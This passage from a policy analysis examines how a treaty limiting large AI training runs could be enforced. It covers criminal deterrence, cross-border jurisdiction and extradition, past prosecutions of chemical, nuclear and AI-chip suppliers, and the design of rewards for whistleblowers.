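The evidence on whether the certainty of punishment deters crime is also more mixed than the usual summary suggests. A programme in Hawaii gave people on probation a short but almost certain jail stay for each violation. In a randomised trial, police arrested 21 percent of them for new crimes within a year, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation. When researchers repeated the experiment at four sites on the American mainland, they found no overall reduction in arrests.

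None of these studies involved people much like AI executives. Most street crime is impulsive, while an illegal training run takes months of planning by people who can calculate the risks and have a lot to lose. They might respond more to longer sentences than a burglar would. But founders of AI companies tend to be confident and may persuade themselves that they will not be caught. A 2016 review of research on corporate crime, led by Natalie Schell-Busey, found that punishment alone had no consistent effect and that a mix of measures, including inspections, worked better.

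This favours spending a limited government budget on detection. If the chance of punishment is 5 percent, raising the maximum sentence from 20 years to 40 would probably add very little deterrence. Raising the chance to 50 percent would multiply the expected punishment by ten.

### Whether punishment comes too late

The most serious objection to relying on criminal law is that it punishes people after the event. A trial takes months or years, but the largest clusters could cross the MIRI draft's threshold in an afternoon. If a single run could produce a system that nobody can control, a conviction would come too late to prevent the harm.

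Criminal penalties can deter people before they act, but only if those people expect a trial. A developer who believes that his system will make him too powerful to prosecute, or that a rival will otherwise destroy the world first, sees almost no chance of punishment if he succeeds, and he does not weigh a prison sentence against a gain as Becker assumed.

The usual reply is that criminal law also lets officials act before harm occurs. Once people have agreed on an illegal run and taken a step towards it, the police can arrest them for conspiracy. American judges can issue search warrants by telephone, and can order a party to stop doing something for up to 14 days without first hearing its side. American chemical weapons law lets the government seek an injunction against mere preparation, and biological weapons law lets officials seize a dangerous agent without a warrant in an emergency.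 An AI statute could give officials similar powers over chips and models. If the run is on rented hardware, a court order to the cloud provider could end it within minutes.

Proposed AI laws include other tools of this kind. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) combines permits and hardware monitoring with emergency government powers. The Future of Life Institute bill lets a state's attorney general ask a court for an injunction, although its liability provisions otherwise depend on harm.

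Officials can only stop a run they know about, which weakens this reply. An emergency warrant is no use if the first evidence of the run is the finished model. It also helps little against the largest clusters, which need monitors on site beforehand.

The objection is weaker for smaller projects, and it exaggerates how much depends on one run. Developers had already trained dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP by 2025 without losing control of the world, so crossing that line once is unlikely to be fatal. Someone trying to build superintelligence in secret would probably need many experiments over a year or more, and each month would be another chance of discovery. If the chance is 10 percent a month and the months are independent, the chance of discovery within a year is

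1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%

At 2 percent a month, the chance of detection within a year is only about 22 percent. If a project hides its chips well, most of that monthly chance would have to come from the people who work there.

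## Offenders, suppliers and evidence in other countries

Suppose a company registered in Ireland hires engineers in Canada, one of them American, to train a model far above the treaty limit. The engineers log in to 5,000 rented chips in Malaysia. Even if all four countries have joined the treaty and made such training a crime, none could easily bring everyone responsible to trial.

### Which country can prosecute whom

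A country's jurisdiction is its legal power to apply its law to a person or event. The most widely accepted basis for jurisdiction is territory, which lets a country punish crimes on its soil whatever the offender's nationality. A crime can take place in several countries at once. In *Libman v. The Queen* (1985), salesmen in Toronto sold worthless mining shares by telephone to Americans, who sent their money to Central America. The Supreme Court of Canada held that Canada could try the organiser because the fraud had a "real and substantial link" to the country. Under that test, Canada could prosecute the engineers for commands they typed there, and Malaysia could also claim jurisdiction over them because the computation happened on its soil.

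The second basis is nationality, which would let the United States prosecute the American engineer even if she had not been home for years. Ireland could prosecute the company on the same basis, but only if its statute covers what Irish companies do abroad. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require statutes to cover companies' conduct abroad.

Universal jurisdiction lets any country try a suspect for a few crimes, such as piracy, torture and war crimes, even if it has no connection with the crime, the suspect or the victims. Countries rarely use it unless the suspect is already on their territory, and no treaty extends it to AI.

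| Country | Link to the run | Who it could prosecute | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The chips are there | Everyone who took part | Most suspects are abroad |
| Canada | The engineers worked there | The engineers, probably the company | The training logs are in Malaysia |
| Ireland | The company is registered there | The company, if the law covers acts abroad | Staff and evidence are abroad |
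| United States | One engineer is a citizen | That engineer | She is in Canada |

Scher and colleagues considered almost exactly this arrangement in their commentary on the MIRI draft agreement. They address banned research by prohibiting many kinds of help, including funding, hosting, supervising and providing chips, so that each country must stop whatever part happens on its own territory. But this list does not apply to oversized training runs. The draft only forbids a country to let an entity within its jurisdiction "conduct" such a run, and Ireland, Canada and Malaysia could each argue that the run was conducted elsewhere. Extending the list to training would remove that argument.

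### Extradition

Extradition is the formal surrender of a suspect to another country for trial. If Malaysia asked Canada to extradite the engineers, a Canadian judge would check the evidence and whether extradition law covered the offence, and then the justice minister would decide. Many countries surrender suspects only under a treaty. An AI treaty could serve as the legal basis for extradition between members that have no other, as the United Nations Convention against Torture does.

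Nearly all extradition law requires dual criminality, which means the conduct must be a crime in both countries. In May 2000 a worm called ILOVEYOU spread from Manila to millions of computers. Investigators traced it to a former student, Onel de Guzman. The Philippines had no law against releasing malicious software, so prosecutors there dropped the case and the United States could not extradite him. The Philippines passed such a law in June, too late to apply it to him.

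Courts usually compare the underlying conduct, so the two countries' laws can differ in wording. In 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, because the United States accused her of deceiving a bank about business in Iran. Her lawyers pointed out that Canada had no equivalent sanctions on Iran. A judge in British Columbia ruled in 2020 that lying to a bank in this way would be fraud in Canada too.

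A numerical threshold allows less of this flexibility. If Malaysia had adopted a new, lower limit and Canada still used the old one, a run between the two limits would be a crime only in Malaysia. Such delays are likely, given that few members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had updated their national laws five years after it listed new nerve agents.

Many countries, including China, France and Brazil, also refuse to extradite their own citizens to most or all other countries. Some treaties address this with a duty to extradite or prosecute, which requires a country that will not hand over a suspect to send the case to its own prosecutors. The Convention against Torture has such a duty, but it can be slow to work, as it was in the case of Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad. Habré had lived in Senegal since 1990, and his victims first filed a complaint there in 2000. In 2012 the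 International Court of Justice ordered Senegal to prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him, and a special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides only for legal assistance, and the MIRI draft does not mention extradition. A treaty that relies on criminal law should include a duty to extradite, preferably with a deadline.

### The Dutch chemical dealer

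The Netherlands used its own courts to punish a citizen for aiding crimes abroad. In the 1980s, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq large amounts of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. Iraqi forces used the gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. Italian police arrested van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States, but after his release he fled to Iraq, where he lived until the American invasion of 2003. Dutch police arrested him after he returned home.

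In December 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. The presiding judge said it was no defence that the attacks would have happened without the defendant's contribution, according to Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*. A chip dealer who supplied an illegal training run would probably try the same argument, since another dealer might well have made the sale.

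Taipei Times (2005) reported that the court acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide because nobody could prove he knew that Iraq would use the chemicals for genocide. He had delivered them before the mass attack on Kurdish villagers. The appeal court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. According to the abstract of *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*, it found he knew that Iraq could and would use chemical weapons against its enemies.

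In 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction but cut his sentence by six months because he had waited so long for trial. The court relied partly on his conduct after the 1988 gas attack on Halabja, which killed 5,000 people. According to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009), he had remained Iraq's only supplier of thiodiglycol after the attack. An AI supplier who kept renting out chips after inspectors had publicly identified a customer's illegal run would be in a similar position.

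Van Anraat also complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the definition of war crimes was too vague. JURIST's *European rights court rejects appeal of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2010) reports that the court replied that using mustard gas was clearly criminal. Defendants in the first AI cases could raise this objection more persuasively, because no long-standing rule of international law prohibits large training runs.

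Van Anraat's penalties were severe. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented his victims, reports in *Dutch businessman Van Anraat has to pay back illegally obtained profits* that Dutch judges ordered him to pay the state €540,000 in profits. But the first conviction came 17 years after the Halabja attack, and only because he had returned to the Netherlands.

### The Belgian exporters

Belgium had a simpler case because the goods left from its own territory and belonged to Belgian companies. Three firms exported isopropanol to Syria between 2014 and 2016. Isopropanol is a solvent used in products such as paint remover, but also an ingredient of sarin. Exporting it to Syria had required a licence since 2013. The court summons listed 96 tonnes, according to RNZ (2018), while a later account of the verdict gives 168.

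The firms said they did not know about the licence rule and that customs officials had known about the shipments. VRT NWS's *Flemish companies exported chemicals to Syria* reported that customs noticed the exports only once the chemicals were already in Syria, and that one company had exported isopropanol five times. The Belgian magazine Knack and the Syrian Archive, a group that collects evidence of abuses in Syria's war, made the case public.

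In February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted the three companies and two managers. One manager received a 12-month prison sentence and the other a suspended four-month sentence, according to Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019). The fines totalled about €920,000, of which the court suspended all but €200,000. The largest fine was against Anex Customs. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) notes that the company had gone bankrupt in 2017.

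The court did not have to decide what Syria did with the solvent, because exporting it without a licence was already an offence. An AI treaty statute should include a similar offence for moving or renting out large numbers of chips without permission. It would carry a shorter sentence than complicity in an illegal run, but prosecutors could prove it from shipping records.

### A. Q. Khan's suppliers

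The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold uranium enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through a network of engineers and companies on several continents. Investigators exposed much of the network in 2003 and 2004. Several countries brought charges, but the results were modest.

| Supplier | Country of trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands, 2005 | One year in prison, eight months of it suspended |
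| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | South Africa, 2007 and 2008 | Suspended sentences |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany, 2008 | Released after time already spent in custody |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland, 2012 | Two years, suspended |
| Urs and Marco Tinner | Switzerland, 2012 | 50 and 41 months, already served |

Dutch prosecutors relied on export law in the Slebos case. According to *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper, 2005), Slebos had sent goods such as graphite, bearings and O-rings to a Pakistani institute without a licence. He and his companies paid €197,500 in fines.

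German prosecutors dropped the more serious charges against Lerch, an engineer accused of selling nuclear technology, after failing to get the evidence they needed. Time reports that Malaysia refused to let Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a central figure in the network, travel to Germany to testify. His written statement was inadmissible because defendants in Germany have the right to question their accusers. South Africa refused to send two other witnesses, and American and British intelligence agencies were reluctant to share what they knew.

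The Swiss case against Friedrich Tinner and his two sons took even longer, partly because the family had worked for the CIA. Swiss prosecutors said there was evidence that the Tinners had cooperated with American officials since at least June 2003 and had sabotaged parts bound for Libya. DW reports that the United States lobbied Switzerland not to indict the family and to destroy sensitive evidence. The Swiss government decided in 2007 to destroy files in the case.

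By then the sons had spent years in custody without a verdict. Urs was held for 1,536 days and Marco for 1,237, according to Libya Business News' *3 Swiss guilty of aiding Libyan nuclear program* (2012). In 2012 the court accepted a plea bargain and sentenced Urs to 50 months and Marco to 41, about as long as each had already spent in custody. The bargain also kept evidence about the CIA out of court, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *Closing the Tinners Swiss Criminal Case* notes.

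Khan himself never stood trial. Pakistan pardoned him in 2004 after a televised confession and did not let foreign investigators question him. The United States imposed sanctions on him and twelve associates, including Tahir and Lerch, according to Dawn.

AI cases would probably face the same problem with secret evidence. An intelligence agency that found a hidden cluster by intercepting messages would not want to explain its methods in a foreign courtroom. Since 1980, American law has let judges approve summaries of classified documents for use at trial, and other countries could adopt similar rules. A better solution is to use the secret tip to decide where to search, then build the case on the chips and logs the police seize.

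Even ordinary evidence is slow to cross borders. In 2013 a panel advising President Barack Obama found that foreign requests to the United States for digital records took about ten months on average. A cloud provider may routinely delete its usage logs long before that. An AI treaty should therefore require members to preserve such records within hours of a request, even if courts take much longer to decide who may read them.

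### Smuggling AI chips to China

American prosecutions for smuggling AI chips are the closest existing equivalent to a prosecution for illegal training. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips to China, and under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 a wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts eleven people charged since November 2025, in four cases involving about $974 million in chips and servers.

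| Case | Goods | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa, Florida | 400 A100 chips exported; 50 H200s and 10 supercomputers stopped | A fake property company; shipment through Malaysia and Thailand |
| Houston, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | False labels and shipping papers |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Orders for 750 servers, then 500 more; both failed | Invented buyers in Thailand |
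| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers, of which $510 million reached China | A front company in Southeast Asia; dummy servers |
| Earthmade, California | More than $300 million of servers | Shipment through Malaysia |

These quantities would matter under an AI treaty. The 400 A100s from the Tampa case, running at half their rated 16-bit speed, could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six months. $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s at 2025 prices, and those chips, also at half speed, could reach the limit in just under five days.

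Smugglers have to coordinate, and this often leaves vivid evidence. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that when Matthew Kelly drafted a sales pitch, his partner Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA" and added that nobody could use the conversation as evidence against them. Prosecutors put the messages in the court record. A company's compliance checks stopped the first of the group's two orders, so screening by suppliers sometimes works.

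Inspections do not always work. The Super Micro indictment alleges that Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, helped set up dummy servers for an inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that a recording captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before. The same methods could fool a treaty inspector who only counted boxes and read labels.

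Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He must testify if prosecutors ask. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. The company is not a defendant. Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027, almost four years after the scheme allegedly began.

Few sentences are known so far, and they may be much shorter than the maximum. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The extra day helps the defendant, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only on sentences longer than a year. In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison,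 and a second defendant, Benlin Yuan, faces up to 20 if convicted (US Department of Justice, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*).

Prosecutors have also had setbacks. In one of the five cases that EconoTimes covers, a court excluded key evidence. In a related case about stolen AI secrets, a federal judge acquitted a former Google engineer of espionage but upheld his conviction for theft. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that the engineer had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Prosecutors will lose more often under statutes that require them to prove more about a foreign government's role.

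Companies with assets in the United States are easier to punish. Gerut reports that Applied Materials received a civil penalty of $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million worth of chip-making equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. A penalty of twice the value of the goods comes closer to deterring a violation than the fines in current AI laws.

People outside the prosecuting country are the hardest to reach. Steven Chang, a former Super Micro manager, lives in Taiwan and remains at large, and Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States. But Taiwan can bring its own cases, and in August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 restricted servers had entered China. Prosecution under another country's own law can sometimes make up for the lack of an extradition treaty.

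China is unlikely to help with any of this. Its embassy in Washington told Gerut that the United States abuses export controls. Buying an American chip is not a crime in China, so a request to extradite a buyer would fail for lack of dual criminality. American policy has been inconsistent. The Wire China notes that President Trump announced he would allow sales of H200s to China on the same day in December 2025 that prosecutors revealed the Houston case, which involved many H200s. An AI treaty that China had joined would at least require both governments to treat the same conduct as a violation.

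### A crime based on nationality

Export controls mostly apply to goods, but a country can also restrict what its own people do abroad. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would prohibit "US persons" from advancing AI in China, including by doing research there or working with Chinese organisations. It would also ban trade in AI technology between the two countries, with violations subject to the criminal penalties in the Export Control Reform Act.

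In American export law, US persons include citizens, permanent residents and companies organised in the United States, wherever they are. A law that applied to US persons would therefore reach an American engineer in Shanghai even if China had not made the same conduct a crime. The Commerce Department set a precedent in October 2022, when it began to require licences for US persons who supported advanced chip production in China. Several Chinese companies quickly lost American staff.

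Hawley's approach would suit a treaty poorly in its present form because it restricts AI work according to the country involved rather than the danger. An American who helped a Chinese hospital train a small model could break the law, while one who joined an enormous training run in Malaysia would not. It could also prevent American and Chinese researchers from working together on safety. A treaty statute could keep the nationality rule but replace the ban on AI work with China with a ban on exceeding the treaty's limits anywhere.

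Nationality rules still leave a large gap, since American law would not cover a project that hired no Americans. Each country also has to pass its own rule, and a suspect usually has to return home before anyone can arrest him.

### When a country refuses

A country that refused to criminalise illegal training could become a haven. If Malaysia had no such law, the Irish company could move its engineers there, and neither Canada nor Ireland could have them extradited. Malaysia might welcome the investment. The result would be much the same if Malaysia passed the law but would not extradite or prosecute anyone.

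Other countries could still charge their own nationals, the suppliers and anyone who sent money. They could also wait for suspects to travel, so someone in de Guzman's position today could be arrested while changing planes abroad. An engineer with an international career would lose a lot if she could never safely leave Malaysia, though this may not matter to someone who expects to become very rich there.

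Arresting travellers can put the arresting country's own citizens at risk. After Canada arrested Meng, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, for more than a thousand days. China released them in 2021, when the United States reached an agreement with Meng and dropped its extradition request. A small country might therefore refuse a request to arrest a prominent AI executive.

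The MIRI draft puts more pressure on the country than on the suspect. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips. If a member tolerated an illegal run, another member could raise a formal complaint, which the accused country would have to acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. The Executive Council could then call for sanctions or order the country to give up hardware. These measures seem a more reliable way to stop a run than extradition, but they would leave the people who organised it unpunished.

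### Proposals for an international crime

Another way to close havens is to make the conduct a crime that many countries can prosecute. Around the turn of the century, the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, drafted a convention that would do this for those weapons, but governments have never adopted it. The draft would make it an international crime for anyone, including a government official, to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or use these weapons, or to help someone else do so. Each member country would have to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on its territory, even for a crime committed abroad by a foreigner.

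Under an AI version, the engineers in Canada would face arrest in every member country they visited. But a government could abuse the convention by arresting a rival's engineers on holiday and accusing them of a run that their own country considered lawful. The convention could reduce this risk by allowing a prosecution only after the treaty's technical body had confirmed that nobody had authorised the run.

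Scher and colleagues suggest a wider definition of crimes against humanity, which would go further and cover researchers who deliberately seek superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court defines these crimes as acts such as murder and extermination committed knowingly as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A training run is not an attack in this sense, so the Court's member states would have to amend the definition.

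An offence under the suggested wording would also be very hard to prove, because nearly every developer would claim to be trying to benefit the people of Earth, and many would believe it. Making it an offence to knowingly exceed the treaty's limits would avoid that problem, but many governments would object to putting a licensing violation in the same category as extermination.

An amendment of this kind needs the support of two-thirds of the Court's members and binds only those that accept it. The Court also has no police and relies on governments to make arrests. It issued a warrant for Russian President Vladimir Putin in 2023, but when he visited Mongolia, a member of the Court, the next year, the government received him with a guard of honour instead of arresting him.

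## Paying insiders who report violations

The insiders best placed to reveal a hidden training run would risk their careers by reporting it and usually gain nothing. Several American programmes address the same problem in other fields by paying informants a share of the penalties resulting from their information.

### How the SEC programme works

The best-known programme belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis.

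The SEC's whistleblower process begins when someone sends the agency a tip about a possible breach of securities law, which they can do anonymously if they have a lawyer. The tip must contain original information, meaning something the person knows or has worked out independently. It must also be voluntary, so a person who talks only after investigators have asked cannot claim an award. SEC staff then decide whether to investigate. If the case ends in penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and the informant has 90 days to apply. If the SEC agrees that the tip led to the result, it must pay 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, shared among everyone who qualifies.

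The SEC presumes that an informant should get the full 30 percent if that is unlikely to exceed $5 million and the informant did nothing that counts against them, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). For larger awards, it weighs how important the information was and how much the informant helped. It may pay more for exposing misconduct abroad, which is hard to detect without an insider. The money comes from a fund financed by violators' penalties.

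The totals vary a lot from year to year. The table combines figures from the 2025 report, the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and, for the latest year, Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

| Year to 30 September | Individual awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
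| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

In 2025 the SEC made 48 awards and turned down 275 people, a success rate of about 15 percent. This is a better guide to a whistleblower's odds than the number of tips per award. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in 2024 and paid roughly one person for every 530, but that ratio makes the odds look worse than they are because two individuals sent more than 14,000 of the tips. Most people who receive an award also sent their tips years earlier. An engineer with training logs would presumably have a better chance than 15 percent, but she could not count on it.

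An insider cannot count on consistent award decisions either. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* in *Whistleblower Network News*, an advocacy outlet. The year still ended with more awards than the one before. Future totals also depend on how many cases the agency chooses to bring. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts the year's enforcement actions at 348 and the money ordered at about $1.1 billion, both lower than the year before. This drop in penalties will probably lead to fewer awards in later years.

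### How large a reward has to be

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) summarises a 2016 model of whistleblower rewards by the legal scholar Yehonatan Givati. In the model, the best reward rises with the violator's expected gain and with how much the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting. A larger gain makes a violation harder to deter, so the government needs a higher chance of hearing about it. When whistleblowers have more to lose, the government must pay more for the same chance of a report.

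For an insider who cares only about money, the condition for reporting is

q × R > C

where q is the chance of payment, R the award and C what reporting costs her. If the award is a share s of the fine F, the fine has to satisfy

F > C / (q × s)

An engineer who would lose $10 million in shares and future salary by reporting her employer, and who thinks she has a 20 percent chance of being paid, needs an award of more than $50 million to expect a net gain. If she receives the maximum share of the fine, 30 percent, the fine has to be over $167 million. At the minimum share of 10 percent, it has to be over $500 million.

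| Chance of payment | Award needed | Fine needed at 30% | Fine needed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | $667 million | $2 billion |
| 20% | $50 million | $167 million | $500 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $67 million | $200 million |
| 80% | $12.5 million | $42 million | $125 million |

These fines are far above the maximums in most current AI laws. California's SB 53 has a maximum of $1 million, so a single violation would not pass the SEC's threshold for an award. And $10 million may be too low for the most sought-after researchers. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

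The table also assumes that the engineer is indifferent to risk, which few people are when most of their wealth is at stake. Economists often assume instead that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. Suppose she has $15 million and will certainly lose $10 million of it by reporting. A 20 percent chance of payment would then tempt her only if the award were about $1.2 billion, while with an 80 percent chance, about $15 million would be enough. The exact numbers depend heavily on the assumption, but risk aversion makes an unlikely award less attractive than a likely one with the same expected value. A government that wants reports from people like her should make payment likely and predictable before it raises the maximum.

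A moral motive reduces the award needed. If the engineer would give up $6 million to see the run stopped, the award only has to make up for the other $4 million. With a 20 percent chance of payment, the award would have to be $20 million, which is 30 percent of a $67 million fine.

The risk of collusion limits how large the reward can be. If a company faced a fine of $100 million and its informant received $120 million, the two could arrange a violation, report it and split the $20 million difference. Beri and Baker therefore advise always keeping the reward smaller than the sanction. A 30 percent share is well below that limit.

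A company can also collude with its staff by paying them to keep quiet, and a reward of 30 percent of the fine does less to prevent that. If the fine were $1 billion, the first person to report could collect $300 million. Leaving aside the personal consequences of reporting, the company would have to offer about that much to everyone who knew about the run. It could afford to pay three people, but paying four would cost more than the fine. An insider could also take the money and report anyway, since no court would enforce the bargain. Rewards therefore work better against projects with many staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes among six possible layers of verification and describes them as relatively simple and ready to use. It similarly concludes that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number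 and loyalty of the accomplices.

### When there is no fine to share

A reward set as a percentage of the fine is worth nothing if the government collects no fine. In 2025, for example, the SEC issued an order in favour of a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved the staff a lot of time, but it paid nothing because it had collected nothing from the violators by then.

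This could be the normal outcome under an AI treaty. The main penalties in the Sanders-Casar bill are prison and the dissolution of the company, neither of which produces money. A start-up that has spent everything on one illegal model has little left for a court to take. And if inspectors stop a training run early, which is the best result for everyone else, there may be no large penalty.

One remedy is to pay insiders a share of the value of the hardware that the government seizes. At 2025 prices, 5,000 H100s were worth about $156 million, so a 30 percent share would be $47 million, close to what the engineer needs. But insiders would get nothing when the chips are rented from an innocent cloud provider, and very little for reporting small clusters, where insiders matter most.

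Another method is a fixed bounty, which the government announces in advance and pays once officials have confirmed the violation. The US State Department's rewards for information on terrorists work roughly this way. In 2003 the department paid $30 million to the informant who revealed where Saddam Hussein's two sons were hiding, and it did not have to fine anybody first. The table compares the three methods, assuming a $50 million bounty.

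| Violation reported | 30% of the fine | 30% of seized chips | Fixed bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company pays a $1 billion fine for a run on rented chips | $300 million | Nothing | $50 million |
| Insolvent start-up owns 5,000 H100s | Nothing | $47 million | $50 million |
| Small group hides 100 H100s and its leaders go to prison | Nothing | $0.9 million | $50 million |

The bounty is the only one of the three that would cover a $10 million loss in all of these cases, but it brings back the danger of collusion. Seventeen H100s, one more than the MIRI draft agreement allows outside a declared facility, cost about $530,000. If reporting any hidden cluster earned $50 million, somebody would be tempted to set one up and have a friend report it. The threat of prison would deter most people, but perhaps not everyone for that much money. The government could pay much less for clusters that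 had done little training, and refuse to pay anyone who had helped plan the violation or had a private deal with the planners.

Bounties also need funding. The SEC's fund held $319 million at the end of the 2025 financial year, enough for six awards of $50 million. A treaty fund of similar size could draw on fees from declared data centres. It would not have to pay often, because no award is due when the prospect of one deters a violation.

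The two methods can work together. An insider could receive a guaranteed minimum when inspectors confirm her report and a percentage of the fine later if a court imposes a large one. The minimum would give her the certainty that the SEC's programme lacks, and the later payment would rise with the size of the company and its gain.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowing cases to test how well insiders fit the description assumed so far, of people who weigh money against risk. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each one, they spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading interviews and news reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and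 what happened.

The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his forties with a good job. At least 90 percent were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were middle-ranking employees or executives. Most worked for organisations with more than 10,000 staff. The wrongdoing was usually still going on, and it typically lasted about three years where its length is known. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering it.

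Half of the whistleblowers' first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but by the final report at least 83 percent had gone outside. A treaty body that receives a report may therefore be hearing from someone whose managers have already ignored the same complaint.

The percentages below are ranges because the sources did not always settle the question. The lower figure counts only the clear cases, and the higher one adds all the unclear ones.

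| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | 87–100% |
| Grudge | 33–63% |
| Financial motive of any kind | 27% |
| Deterred by social pressure | 47–77% |
| Deterred by fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Deterred by doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Took part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |

The retaliation included harassment in at least eight cases and unfair dismissal in at least six. Four people received death threats. But whistleblowing helped the careers of between 17 and 30 percent of the sample.

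Only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so the low share with a financial motive is weak evidence of what people would do if offered a large reward. Beri and Baker found just one case in which money may have been the only motive, that of Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst who warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's fraud years before it collapsed.

The study's main weakness, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, is its selection of cases. Everyone in the sample reported something and became known for it, so it leaves out those who saw wrongdoing and said nothing, the people a reward is supposed to reach. They tried to make up for this by looking at colleagues who had stayed silent, but the information was too limited to publish. Famous cases probably also understate how often whistleblowers seek anonymity, which only four of the 30 did, and may overstate how often employers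 retaliate, since retaliation makes a case more newsworthy.

The sample is also small. If 17 of 30 randomly chosen people suffered retaliation, the true rate among notable whistleblowers could be anywhere from about 39 to 74 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American, and none involved a company training frontier AI. The median organisation in the sample had about 38,000 employees. A secret training project would probably involve far fewer people, so its managers would find it easier to work out who had talked.

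Beri and Baker still recommend large rewards because AI insiders give up unusually lucrative careers in a close-knit industry. They suggest a share above the SEC's 30 percent unless the fines are high enough. They would introduce the programme gradually, because companies might cite a very generous one as a reason to resist audits.

### Studies with a comparison group

To find out whether rewards increase reporting, researchers need to compare people who could earn one with similar people who could not. The False Claims Act, an American law from 1863, allows this comparison. It lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, but it does not cover people who expose fraud on shareholders or customers.

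In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared health care with other industries. The government pays many of the bills in health care, and suits under the False Claims Act, which rewards whistleblowers, are common. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds there, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so the Act may not explain the whole gap, but a nearly threefold difference is hard to attribute to chance or to the character of health care employees.

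In a later study of reward size, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used confidential records of False Claims Act suits. They reported in 2021 that larger financial incentives were associated with more suits and with a larger share of suits that the Justice Department chose to join. The larger share suggests that the money did not mainly attract people with weak cases.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied whether rewards deter fraud, which matters more for a treaty. Some companies already faced similar claims under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares, so the SEC's programme changed less for them. Compared with those companies, the ones newly exposed to paid whistleblowers became roughly 12 to 22 percent less likely to commit accounting fraud. This is probably the most encouraging result for an AI programme, though the companies studied expected to stay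 in business and pay their fines.

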